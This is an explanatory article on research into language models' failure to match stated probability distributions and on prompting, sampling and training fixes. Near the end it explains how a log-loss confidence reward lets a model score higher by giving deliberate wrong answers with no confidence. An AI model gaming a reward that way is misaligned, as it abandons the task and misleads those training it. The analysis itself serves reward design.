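A teacher who uses a model to write a quiz wants the correct answer to fall on A, B, C and D equally often, and a polling firm wants simulated respondents to give each answer as often as the real population does. Models are bad at matching such proportions when the prompt states them.

### How far the outputs miss

Lovering and colleagues gave 12 models from 2023 and 2024 sentences in which the probabilities of the next word should follow from numbers in the text. For a marble drawn from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, the probability of "red" should be about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%, as if the larger number made red the correct answer. The tests included 165,000 marble problems, 33,600 word problems (such as lightning striking one of 17 spruces and 99 cedars) and 4,500 problems about picking a number from a range.

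The order of the options influenced some models more than the stated proportions did. GPT-4o mini often favoured the first option and Llama 3.1 8B the second. The option words also had an effect, as GPT-4o mini tended to pick the first colour when the second was white. Instruction tuning made models keep to the listed options. Gemma 2 27B's total probability for the two colours rose from 54% to almost 100%, but a model that keeps to the options can still divide the probability badly between them.

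In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 draws from each of 15 distributions. With a separate call for each draw, ten models failed a statistical test on every distribution, and the other passed only on a 70/30 choice. When each model wrote all 1,000 draws in one response, which let it compensate for what it had already written, the best model passed on six distributions and the median model on one.

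A test on 1,000 draws can detect errors too small to matter in practice, but the errors in two applied tasks were large. When Zhao and colleagues asked for quiz questions with correct answers spread evenly over four positions, GPT-4o put 46.8% of the answers in position B and 5.5% in D. They also had six models each write 1,000 image descriptions of a person in a coat. The prompt stated the target shares for gender and ethnicity, a normal distribution for height, and equal shares for seven coat colours.

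| Model | Women | Hispanic | Standard deviation of height | Most common coat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 50.5% | 20.0% | 10 cm | 14.3% for each colour |
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 0% | 3.0 cm | Green, 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.6% | 6.0% | 5.6 cm | Green, 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.7% | 27.1% | 3.9 cm | Red, 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3% | 6.5% | 0.9 cm | Green, 96% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.2% | 42.9% | 1.5 cm | Green, 55% |
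| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.7% | 10.3% | 3.9 cm | Red, 54% |

The models err in opposite directions on gender, so no single adjustment to the stated shares would suit them all.

Newer models have the same problem. In July 2026, Jang and colleagues reported how far models' outputs were from five stated targets. The average total variation distance was 0.29 for GPT-5.4, 0.35 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o. When asked 200 times for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time. GPT-5.4 did much better, giving its most common answer, 73, in 11% of draws.

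Gu, De and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* how an attacker can exploit such a bias. They asked Gemini models to act as a guard that inspects one of four servers at random, in 1,024 separate calls. An attacker who has watched the guard will attack the server it inspects least. If the guard inspected each server equally often, the attacker would succeed 75% of the time, but the success rate was 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anyone planning to rely on a more recent model can check it for errors this large with 200 requests for a fair coin flip.

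### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Jang and colleagues tried eight prompts that asked GPT-4o for one draw per call. Some mentioned the model's bias, included examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. The average distance from the five targets stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. Two other prompts asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution, either as a list of 20 draws or as a set of probabilities from which a program then drew. Both reduced the distance to 0.03, about what chance alone would produce.

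One of the failed prompts had GPT-4o think of a random number between 0 and 1 and choose option A if the number was below 0.7. This would select A 70% of the time if the numbers were uniformly distributed, but GPT-4o's numbers were all between 0.23 and 0.65, so it chose A every time.

Rewording the prompt can reduce the bias without removing it. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, stating the probabilities of both outcomes instead of one cut the average error of Llama 3.1 70B from about 25 percentage points to 12. The best wording differed between models, and longer reasoning did not help consistently.

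Asking for a list works well for simple targets, but the items are not independent draws. GPT-4o's lists of 20 had almost the same order in every call, so always taking the first item would give nearly the same answer each time. Shuffling the list with a program before taking items from it prevents this. In long lists, Gu and colleagues found that models struggled to produce the number of items requested, and that a model asked for 1,024 numbers could repeat the same sequence of ten.

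Success on these targets also reveals little about a model's knowledge, because the prompt already contains the distribution. The smallest models can still fail. Arabi and colleagues found that the probabilities Qwen2.5 1.5B wrote out had a median total variation distance of 0.71 from those in the prompt.

### Why temperature cannot repair the wrong preference

If the logits of two outcomes differ by $d$, sampling at temperature $T$ gives them odds of $e^{d/T}$. To reach target odds of $r$, the user therefore needs

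$$T = \frac{d}{\ln r}$$

When the prompt asked for a 70/30 split, GPT-4o's logits for the two options differed by 14.75, so producing that split would require a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, and at that setting the odds are still about 1,600 to 1. Stating the target widened the difference, which was only 6.5 when the prompt gave no proportions.

When the model gives the higher probability to the outcome that should be rarer, $d$ and $\ln r$ have opposite signs, and the formula gives a negative temperature. Sampling temperatures are positive, so changing the temperature cannot reverse which outcome is more likely. The small model that gave heads the higher probability for a coin that almost always lands tails would need a temperature of −0.14.

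Changing the temperature can change the order of outcomes when an outcome has several wordings, but not in a way that corrects the model's preference. Suppose "fraud" has one wording with a probability of 40%, and "honest" has three wordings with 20% each. At a temperature of 1, "honest" is more likely, at 60%. Halving the temperature squares each wording's probability before rescaling, so "fraud" becomes more likely, at 57%. The result depends on how many wordings each outcome has, which is unrelated to the target proportions.

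With more than two outcomes, one temperature also has to fit several differences at once. Arabi and colleagues used the right answers to choose the best temperature for their small model on each of 100 targets, but this removed only 19% of the excess error, less than fine-tuning did. Gu and colleagues raised the temperature of Qwen3 models as far as 10. The samples still failed every test, and the models failed more often to put their answers in the required format as the temperature rose. Temperature can add some variety to open-ended text, but Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that instruction-tuned models still wrote similar responses at high temperatures.

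### Drawing the outcome with a random number generator

When the user can list the outcomes and knows their probabilities, it is best to have a program choose the outcome instead of the model. For a 70/30 choice between A and B, the program draws a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and selects A if it is below 0.7. If the task also needs text, the program puts the outcome into the prompt, for example by asking for a description of a woman in a green coat. For exact totals, it can shuffle a list of 505 women and 495 men and use each entry once, which removes chance variation in the totals. When several attributes matter, the program should draw them together from their joint distribution, because separate draws would make them independent.

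Letting the model run the random number generator itself is riskier. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code, but the draws were still far from uniform, apparently because the system started the generator from the same state each time. Telling the model to start it from the current time fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction, and calls made at almost the same moment could still favour certain numbers.

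It is safer to supply the random number in the prompt and let the model convert it. Given 0.639 and a list of seven colours, Qwen3-32B multiplied the number by seven, rounded down to 4 and chose the colour at position 4, counting from zero. With this method, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed a test for ten equally likely digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed one for a normal distribution. The conversion is ordinary arithmetic, so a program can do it with less compute and without mistakes.

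### Selecting from finished texts

Putting the outcome into the prompt can change more than the proportions. A model asked for "a woman in a coat" may write about different women from those it would have described unprompted. Rejection sampling avoids this by filtering finished texts, as with the biographies of scientists. If category $k$ has a share $\pi_k$ in the model's outputs and should have $q_k$, the program keeps each text in that category with probability

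$$\frac{q_k/\pi_k}{M}, \qquad M = \max_j \frac{q_j}{\pi_j}$$

It keeps one text in $M$ on average. It keeps texts at random within each category, so the result is the minimum-KL update for those shares.

The program would keep all of GPT-4o's image descriptions of women and about a third of those of men, which takes two drafts for each description kept. Llama 4 Scout would need 18 drafts for each one kept, because it so rarely wrote about men. The method can't raise GPT-4o's share of Hispanic people, because none of the model's 1,000 descriptions was of a Hispanic person.

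*Flipping Against All Odds* prompts the language model with a candidate coin flip, the distribution it came from and the target distribution, and has the model decide whether to accept the flip. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average error over 101 target probabilities fell from about 20 percentage points to 6. Chance variation would account for roughly 3 of those 6 points. This is an interesting result about models, but the candidates must come from a random source outside the model, and that source could simply draw from the target distribution.

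### Random strings written by the model

A user who can't run a program can ask the model to create its own randomness. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) instruct the model to write a random string and then calculate its choice from that string. Models often did this by adding up the characters' numerical codes and taking the remainder after division. For a 70/30 choice between A and B, the model could divide the sum by 10 and choose A if the remainder is 0 to 6, and B otherwise.

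The method can work even when the individual characters are biased. Suppose the choice between two options depends on whether the sum is even, and each character independently has a 70% chance of an odd code. With $n$ characters, the probability of an even sum is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[1 + (1 - 2 \times 0.7)^n\right]$$

This is 30% for one character but 50.005% for ten. Misaki and Akiba also prove a limit on the error for strings whose characters depend on one another, if no character is too predictable from those before it.

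The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence from two targets, averaged over ten sets of 100 draws and multiplied by 1,000. The nine-way target gives one option 36% and the others 8% each.

| Model | 70/30, plain request | 70/30, random string | Nine-way, plain request | Nine-way, random string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 | 290.3 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111.5 | 3.5 | 297.3 | 44.9 |
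| o4-mini | 86.1 | 13.1 | 61.6 | 18.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 109.5 | 2.5 | 260.6 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 138.2 | 18.1 |
| Random number generator | 1.9 | 1.9 | 13.7 | 13.7 |

GPT-4o's score of 117.3 is what a model gets by giving the more likely answer every time, and its score of 9.6 corresponds to an error of about 13 percentage points. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, came close to the generator. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often got the arithmetic wrong. The method also fails if the model uses only part of the string, such as a first character that is nearly always the same.

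### When the outputs cannot be listed

A random number generator needs a list of options and a probability for each, but no one can list every valid joke or short story. *Do LLMs Play Dice?* (2024) found that programming tools did little to improve sampling when the task implied the distribution without stating it.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) asks the model for several responses at once, each with a probability. A typical prompt requests five responses sampled at random from the full distribution, and a program can then draw one according to the stated probabilities. In creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from direct requests.

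Their explanation for the lack of variety starts with the people who rate responses during training. Among 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct, the raters tended to find the more typical text more helpful. If typicality has weight $\alpha$ in the ratings and training uses a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, equally good answers end up with probabilities proportional to

$$a(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

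where $a(y)$ is the probability before this training. An exponent above 1 favours the commonest answers, much as a low temperature does. A higher temperature could reverse that, so the weak results with temperature suggest that it is only part of the problem.

Stated probabilities are accurate only if the model's estimate of the target distribution is accurate. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for US states, its stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, closely matched the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text (KL divergence 0.12). A user who wanted states in proportion to population would still have to supply the population figures.

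Asking for probabilities may be unnecessary if the goal is only variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for all the answers in one list. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 87% of the valid answers with stated probabilities and 93% without them. Llama 8B covered 94% with them and 92% without.

Random strings can also make open-ended text more varied. Misaki and Akiba used them to raise DeepSeek-R1's average on NoveltyBench, which counts how many of eight responses are distinct, from 4.7 to 6.2. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 gave 5.6, with a slightly higher score on a measure that also considers quality.

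None of these methods guarantees proportions among texts that nobody has classified. The practical compromise is to choose the features that matter, such as a story's setting and the main character's gender, and pick their values with a random number generator. The model's tendencies will still determine everything else, so the stories may share a plot or use the same few names.

### Simulated survey respondents

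Polling firms and social scientists often simulate a survey by describing a person in the prompt, asking for that person's answer and repeating this for many people. Jang and colleagues tested the method on 100 Pew Research Center survey questions with five-point answer scales, using 100 personas defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. To measure how much the answers varied, they sampled 100 persona–question pairs and ran each one 50 times. GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times for 57 of the pairs.

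The table compares this method with two alternatives. "Varied prompts" means randomly changing the option order, question phrasing and persona position in each call. "One description" means asking once for the population's answers as a set of probabilities, without personas. The figures are average total variation distances from the real survey results.

| Model | Personas | Personas, varied prompts | One description |
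|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

More representative personas did not solve the problem. GPT-4o's error was 0.48 when Jang and colleagues based the personas on people who had answered each question. Even on the 25 questions where the description was least accurate, its error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for personas. So for a population estimate, one description is cheaper and more accurate. But an error of 0.22 is still large, and the user can't measure the error for a population that no one has surveyed.

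Some simulations need an answer from each person, for example when the simulated people later talk to one another. Varied prompts help here, though the variation comes from the model's sensitivity to details that shouldn't affect a person's opinion. Some of this variation was still informative. With varied prompts, the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans correlated more closely with the real ones (0.68 instead of 0.57) and pointed in the right direction on more questions (76% instead of 64%). Changing only the spacing, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect.

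A pollster could also ask the model for a distribution over answers for each persona, then draw that persona's answer with a random number generator. This takes no more calls than the usual method and varies the answers without relying on the model to choose at random. The pollster would still have to compare the results with real people's answers in each group, because a model that describes a whole population fairly well may exaggerate the differences between its groups.

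## Training a model to match a target distribution

A random number generator is little help when nobody can list the valid outputs, or when the model has to make a random choice partway through a longer text. In those cases the model's own probabilities have to be right, and correcting them means changing its weights. Generation with Distributional Control did this in 2020 for constraints on averages. Three methods from 2026 train a model towards a full target distribution, and a related method trains a model's stated confidence.

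### Why scoring answers one at a time concentrates a model

Suppose a model should answer heads 30% of the time, and a developer gives a fixed reward $r_H$ for each heads and $r_T$ for each tails. If the model answers heads with probability $p$, its average reward is

$$p\, r_H + (1-p)\, r_T$$

The expected reward is a straight line in $p$, so it is highest at 0% or 100% heads unless the two rewards are equal. If they are equal, every value of $p$ earns the same expected reward, so no fixed pair of rewards makes 30% better than every other value.

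The same thing happens to features that the reward ignores. In *MaD-RL*, a paper from Meta, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) started with versions of a small Qwen model that used each of five languages about equally often to solve problems. Rewarding only correct answers moved the models towards Chinese on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, towards Spanish on competition mathematics, and largely back to Python on programming problems.

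Adding an entropy bonus doesn't solve this, because it rewards variety whatever the target proportions are. A coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time needs less variety than a fair one. When Arabi and colleagues tried an entropy bonus on a small Qwen model, its median excess total variation on the training targets rose from 0.477 to 0.663.

The reward for an answer therefore has to depend on how often the model already gives that answer. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reward training, makes this possible because it samples a group of responses to each prompt. It scores each response and subtracts the group's mean score to get the response's advantage. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

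Scoring a whole group of responses by its distance from the target distribution gives no training signal. If 48 of 64 responses are heads and the target is 30% heads, the total variation distance is 0.45, so every response scores −0.45. The mean is also −0.45, so every advantage is zero.

Arabi and colleagues tried to fix this by splitting 256 responses into four subgroups of 64 and subtracting the mean of the four subgroup scores. The median distance from most of the training targets ended at 0.55, about where it had started. Heads and tails in the same subgroup still got the same credit, and the four subgroups differed mostly by chance because they were sampled from the same model.

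The repaired score is also biased, because even a perfect sampler's groups differ slightly from the target. Suppose one outcome has a probability of 90% and 64 rare outcomes share the other 10%. Groups of 64 samples from a perfect sampler are 0.106 from the target on average, while a model that always gives the common outcome is 0.100 away. The score would rank that model above the perfect sampler.

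### Training on known token probabilities

Calibration Fine-Tuning, the method of Baldelli and colleagues, uses prompts for which the correct probability of every answer is known. It calculates the target probability of each next token from these answer probabilities, and needs no rewards.

Suppose the valid answers are 10, 12 and 20, with probabilities of 20, 30 and 50%, and each digit is a token. Answers that start with 1 have half of the probability, so the first token should be "1" half of the time. After "1", the next token should be "0" with probability 0.2/0.5, or 40%, and "2" with probability 60%. A prefix tree, which stores answers by their shared openings, makes this easy to compute for thousands of answers. If $P(y)$ is the target probability of answer $y$, the target for token $v$ after the partial answer $s$ is

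$$q(v \mid s) = \frac{\sum_{y \text{ starting with } sv} P(y)}{\sum_{y \text{ starting with } s} P(y)}$$

The end-of-response token counts as a branch. The soft-target version of the method minimises the KL divergence between these targets and the model's next-token probabilities, with the target distribution as the first argument.

The hard-target version draws complete answers from the target distribution and trains on them as ordinary text. On average, this pushes the model in roughly the same direction, because "2" follows "1" in 60% of the drawn answers that start with 1. But one drawn answer carries much less information than the full set of probabilities, so Baldelli and colleagues trained this version for about ten times as many steps.

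The 1,988 training prompts each asked for one random number from a named distribution, such as a Gaussian or a binomial, with stated parameters. Training used 24 families of distributions and held back 12 others for testing, including mixtures with up to four peaks. Training updated only small sets of added weights. The table shows results for five of the 12 models. The error is the Wasserstein distance on the held-back families, divided by the width of the target's middle 90%. The ability score estimates performance across several standard tests.

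| Model | Error: original | Soft | Hard | Ability: original | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.356 | 0.177 | 0.166 | 0.451 | 0.394 | 0.450 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.246 | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.682 | 0.719 | 0.722 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.104 | 0.120 | 0.716 | 0.677 | 0.743 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.168 | 0.196 | 0.186 | 0.480 | 0.463 | 0.461 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.635 | 0.149 | 0.112 | 0.463 | 0.332 | 0.389 |

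Across all 12 models, the error fell by a median factor of two to four. (The Llama model's original error is so large because its answers include a few enormous numbers.) On four models, Baldelli and colleagues gave the soft-target version as many training steps as the hard-target version, and the two sampled about equally well.

The clearest harm was to arithmetic. The average score on GSM8K, with strict marking, fell from 0.494 to 0.321 with soft targets and to 0.414 with hard ones. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on short answers without reasoning made the models reason less. The loss may be avoidable, at least for some models. Qwen3 1.7B fell from 0.69 to 0.48 after 189 steps of soft-target training, but scored 0.69 again in a run of 2,016 steps. The test had only 100 questions, so these scores are imprecise, but a drop of 21 points is too large to dismiss. The longer run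 also lost part of the gain in variety on open-ended requests.

Training on numbers changed how models answered in words. When asked for a random day of the week, the original Qwen3 14B chose Wednesday 80% of the time. Both trained versions chose their top answer about 40% of the time, a large improvement but still well above the 14% that an even choice would give each day. When Gemma 3 27B named random cities, the share of its four most common answers fell from 74% to 15% with soft targets and 24% with hard ones. The share of distinct answers rose for eight of the 12 models and fell for three, including both Llama models. More variety does not necessarily mean better calibration, though, because a request for a random city has no agreed target.

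The training also affected other tasks. When the models wrote medical quiz questions, most of them spread the correct answer more evenly across positions. But soft-target training reduced the share of GPT-OSS 20B's questions in a usable format from 100% to 21%. Its responses to creative prompts became more varied but scored much lower on a measure that combines variety with quality. Anyone using this method should therefore test the model on its actual tasks as well as on sampling.

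### Giving each answer its own credit

The witness advantage of Arabi and colleagues solves the problem of scoring a group. It starts from the squared distance between the model's outcome distribution $p$ and the target $q$:

$$D = \sum_x \bigl(p(x) - q(x)\bigr)^2$$

Raising $p(x)$ slightly changes $D$ at a rate of $2(p(x) - q(x))$. If each outcome $x$ earns a reward $r(x)$, reward training moves the model's weights, on average, in the direction

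$$\sum_x r(x)\, \nabla p(x)$$

where $\nabla p(x)$ is the direction in which $p(x)$ rises fastest. Setting $r(x) = 2(q(x) - p(x))$ therefore moves the model straight downhill on $D$. Statisticians call a function that shows where two distributions differ in this way a witness function.

The model's probability $p(x)$ is unknown, so the method estimates it from the other responses in the group. If response $i$ gives outcome $x_i$, and $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is the share of the other responses that give the same outcome, then

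$$A_i = 2\bigl(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\bigr)$$

Suppose again that 48 of 64 responses are heads and the target is 30%. For each heads response, 47 of the other 63 are also heads, so its value is $2(0.3 - 47/63)$, or about −0.89. For each tails response, 15 of the other 63 are also tails, so its value is $2(0.7 - 15/63)$, or about +0.92. GRPO then subtracts the group mean of −0.44, leaving about −0.45 for each heads and +1.36 for each tails. Training makes tails more likely, and the rewards shrink as the model approaches 30% heads.

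Leaving a response out of the probability estimate for its outcome matters most when the outcome is rare. If an outcome appears once in a group of 64, counting that response would give an estimate of 1.6%, even if the real probability is far lower. This would push the model towards fewer outcomes.

Subtracting the group mean also pushes the model towards fewer outcomes, and about as strongly. Arabi and colleagues show that, with groups of 64, this subtraction moves the ideal end point of training by at most 0.016 in total variation distance. For the 30% coin, their formula gives 29.7% heads. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, it gives no heads at all, even though the error is only half a percentage point. With groups of two, training would favour always giving the most likely outcome.

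Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 80 target distributions for about an hour on one GPU. For the coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the model's probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is still about eight times the target. The table compares the method with supervised training on the same targets. Its first three rows give median excess total variation. IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions.

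| Test | Original | Supervised | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training targets | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| Same families, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| New families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| IFEval | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

The first two rows leave out the Zipf family, whose targets contain many rare outcomes.

Supervised training fitted familiar distributions better but badly damaged the model's other abilities. The training setup probably explains much of that damage. The supervised run changed all the weights, used a learning rate five times as high and had no penalty for moving away from the original model. Arabi and colleagues also didn't tune it to protect other abilities. Baldelli and colleagues used a similar objective with small added weights, and average MMLU scores rose slightly.

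The gains on new families were also uneven, so success on one kind of distribution may not carry over to another. The witness advantage cut the median excess on one new family from 0.606 to 0.139 but left another almost unchanged, at 0.623 compared with 0.615.

Results were better on tasks with at most six answer options. In a separate run, Arabi and colleagues trained the model on coloured balls drawn from urns and on national answers to opinion questions. The training removed 80–92% of the excess error on new prompts of the same kinds, and 61–72% on an unfamiliar task about the book preferences of demographic groups. When the prompts no longer stated the probabilities and the model had to infer them, training still removed 56–69%. The model's MMLU score fell by 2.1 points.

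The size of the credit matters as well as its sign. Arabi and colleagues tested a simpler reward of +1 for outcomes that were too rare in the group and −1 for those that were too common. It worked about as well as the witness advantage on most targets but failed on rare outcomes. In a group of 64, an outcome with a 0.1% target looks too common if it appears even once among the other responses, and too rare if it doesn't appear. The simpler reward therefore keeps raising the outcome's probability until it reaches about 1.1%. On the Zipf targets, the median total variation distance ended at 0.60 with the simpler reward and 0.10 with the witness advantage.

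### Other distances, and a reward for being right

The derivation works for other measures of distance too. For any divergence $D$ between the target and the model, the reward for an outcome is

$$r(x) = -\frac{\partial D}{\partial p(x)}$$

plus any constant that is the same for every outcome. Kulkarni and colleagues derive rewards for four divergences this way. The table applies their formulas to the group with 48 heads, and to a category that should have a third of the outputs but appears only once in a group of 16. Here $m$ is the average of $p$ and $q$.

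| Divergence | Reward | Each heads | Each tails | Rare category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared distance | $q - p$ | −0.45 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| KL, target first | $q/p - 1$ | −0.60 | +1.80 | +4.33 |
| KL, model first | $\ln(q/p)$ | −0.92 | +1.03 | +1.67 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(m/p)$ | −0.18 | +0.32 | +0.58 |

The squared-distance reward cannot exceed a category's target share, so it stays modest even when the category becomes very rare. The KL rewards keep growing as the category gets rarer. GAPO, which Anschel and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the squared-distance case with equal target shares. It includes each response in the frequency used to score that response, which causes the bias that the witness advantage removes.

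MaD-RL either uses a weighted sum of the chosen reward and a reward for correct answers, or uses the chosen reward to adjust the reward of correct answers only. A classifier first assigns each response to a category, so the method can control a property of long texts, such as their language. It can count categories among the responses to one prompt if the target applies to every prompt, or across many prompts if the target applies only on average.

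Kulkarni and colleagues tested the method on the mathematics and programming problems with two target distributions. The even target gave all five languages equal shares. The uneven target excluded the first two languages listed (English and Chinese for mathematics, Python and C++ for programming) and gave each of the other three a third.

On mathematics, the model closely matched the equal-shares target with all four rewards. The table shows the median Jensen–Shannon divergence for the uneven target (in natural-log units, with a maximum of 0.69) and accuracy. The accuracy ranges for MaD-RL cover all four rewards and both targets.

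| Problems | Squared distance | KL, model first | Correct, MaD-RL | Correct, rewarded only for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.0218 | 0.0064 | 80.2–84.0% | 86.7% |
| MATH | 0.0291 | 0.0065 | 38.1–45.4% | 46.7% |
| CodeContests | 0.0949 | 0.0059 | 31.7–35.2% | 37.9% |

KL(model ‖ target) fitted the uneven target best on all three sets of problems, and squared distance fitted it worst. In a simpler test, where the model only chose among five equally correct answers, KL(target ‖ model) did best. Kulkarni and colleagues don't isolate why the results differ, so it makes sense to try both. Their uneven target gave equal shares to every language it allowed, so it is a limited test of targets such as 50%, 30% and 20%.

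These results may also apply to the witness advantage, since it minimises squared distance too, but neither paper compares it with the KL rewards. Excluding each response when computing the frequency of its outcome is harder with KL, because the formulas divide by that frequency, which would be zero for any outcome that appears only once in the group.

Accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with training for correctness alone. Some of this drop comes from the target itself. Before reward training, 46.5% of the model's C++ programs were correct but only 15.1% of its Go programs were, so a target that excludes C++ in favour of Go will usually lower the average. Accuracy ranged from 0.2 points below to 10.4 points above that of the model before any reward training. The exact loss from matching the target is hard to isolate, because the language used for each problem also depended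 on the trained model.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A model's stated confidence needs a different reward. In the method of Damani and colleagues, the model gives an answer and a probability $c$ that the answer is right. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

This is the usual point for a right answer, minus the squared error that the Brier score averages. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

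$$p - (c-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The model does best by stating $c = p$, which gives an average score of $p^2$. This score increases with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If answer A is right with probability 70% and answer B with 30%, the highest possible average scores are 0.49 for A and 0.09 for B.

Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it can reward deliberate mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model could avoid the penalty by giving wrong answers with almost no confidence. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, log loss is subtracted, and the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. An honest attempt earns $0.5 - 0.69$, or −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, stated with 0% confidence, earns zero. The deliberate mistake scores higher whenever the best answer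 has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

The Brier version avoids this because $p^2$ is never negative. But doubling the weight on the penalty would make an honest attempt worth $2p^2 - p$, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%, so the model would again gain from deliberate mistakes on hard questions.

Damani and colleagues prove that suitable bounded scoring rules lead to answers that are accurate and calibrated. In their experiments, accuracy stayed high, and calibration improved even on kinds of questions outside the training data. Their method also did better than separate classifiers trained to assign confidence afterwards.

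Training confidence this way doesn't make the answers follow a distribution. The reward still favours the most likely answer, so a model could learn to give A every time and correctly state 70% confidence. Distribution-aware reward, a method for predicting numbers, comes closer to combining the two goals. According to Arabi and colleagues, Park and colleagues (2026) sample a group of predictions and apply a proper scoring rule to the whole group. Each prediction's reward is the amount it adds to the group's score. The target is still one correct number for each input, though, so the method doesn't teach a model to reproduce known proportions.

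### Choosing a training method

| Method | What the user supplies | Training | Transfer | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-target fine-tuning | Every valid answer and its probability | Median 1.8 minutes on four GPUs | New families, open-ended requests | Worse arithmetic, broken formats |
| Hard-target fine-tuning | Answers drawn from the target | Median 18.3 minutes on four GPUs | Similar | Smaller loss in arithmetic |
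| Witness advantage | Target shares and a program that reads each outcome | One to three hours on one GPU | New families (uneven), opinion questions | MMLU down by up to 2.1 points |
| MaD-RL | Target shares, a classifier, problems with known answers | 1,200 steps, 16 responses per prompt | New problems of the same kind | Fewer correct answers |
| Confidence reward | Questions with known answers | Ordinary reward training with a new reward | Other kinds of questions | Does not fix output proportions |

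The training times are not directly comparable because Baldelli and colleagues trained models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, while the witness advantage results come from a model with 1.5 billion. All the times are short for language model training, so preparing the data and testing for side effects may well take longer than the training.

For short answers with known probabilities, hard-target fine-tuning is a sensible first choice because it uses ordinary training software and needs only draws from the target. Soft targets give a similar result with fewer steps when the user can list every answer. The witness advantage and MaD-RL are more useful for longer texts, where the user usually can't specify the right probability of each text but can classify it afterwards. For example, a polling firm could use them to make free-text answers match known shares of opinion, though it would still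 have to check the classifier's labels by hand after training.

### Outcomes the model never produces

Methods that train a model on its own samples have trouble with outcomes that never appear in them. If all 64 responses in a group are heads, the witness advantage gives each one $2(0.3 - 1)$, or −1.4. Subtracting the group mean, which is also −1.4, leaves every advantage at zero, so a model that always answers heads learns nothing, although it is as far from the target as it can be.

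Rare outcomes also learn slowly. For a simple model with one adjustable score per outcome, the average push on an outcome's score is

$$p(x)\,\bigl[r(x) - \bar r\bigr]$$

where $\bar r$ is the model's average reward. With a squared-distance reward, the push almost vanishes when $p(x)$ is close to zero. KL divergence with the target first seems to solve this, because its average reward is zero and the push becomes $q(x) - p(x)$. A category with a target of 20% and a current probability of 0.1% would get a push of 0.199, the same as in supervised training on draws from the target.

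However, a small group can't measure such a low probability. At 0.1%, the category appears in only 1.6% of groups of 16. When it does appear, its measured frequency is at least 1/16, so its reward is at most $0.2 \times 16 - 1$, or 2.2. The exact formula would give 199. The average push toward the category is therefore about a hundredth of what it would be under the exact formula.

Supervised training avoids the problem because the examples come from the target. If a category should make up 20% of the outputs, it makes up about 20% of the training examples, however rarely the model produces it. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore began with a short round of supervised training. The original model used English for nearly all the mathematics problems and Python for nearly all the programming problems, so they collected correct solutions in each of the five languages to train on. They chose the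 version that used all five languages, because the most accurate version answered everything in its strongest language.

Even this did not always last, because in some runs a language in the target fell below 2% of the outputs during reward training. Once the language was missing from a group, that group's rewards could not bring it back. A user can catch this by tracking every category's share during training, and can restore a vanishing category by adding supervised examples of it before continuing.
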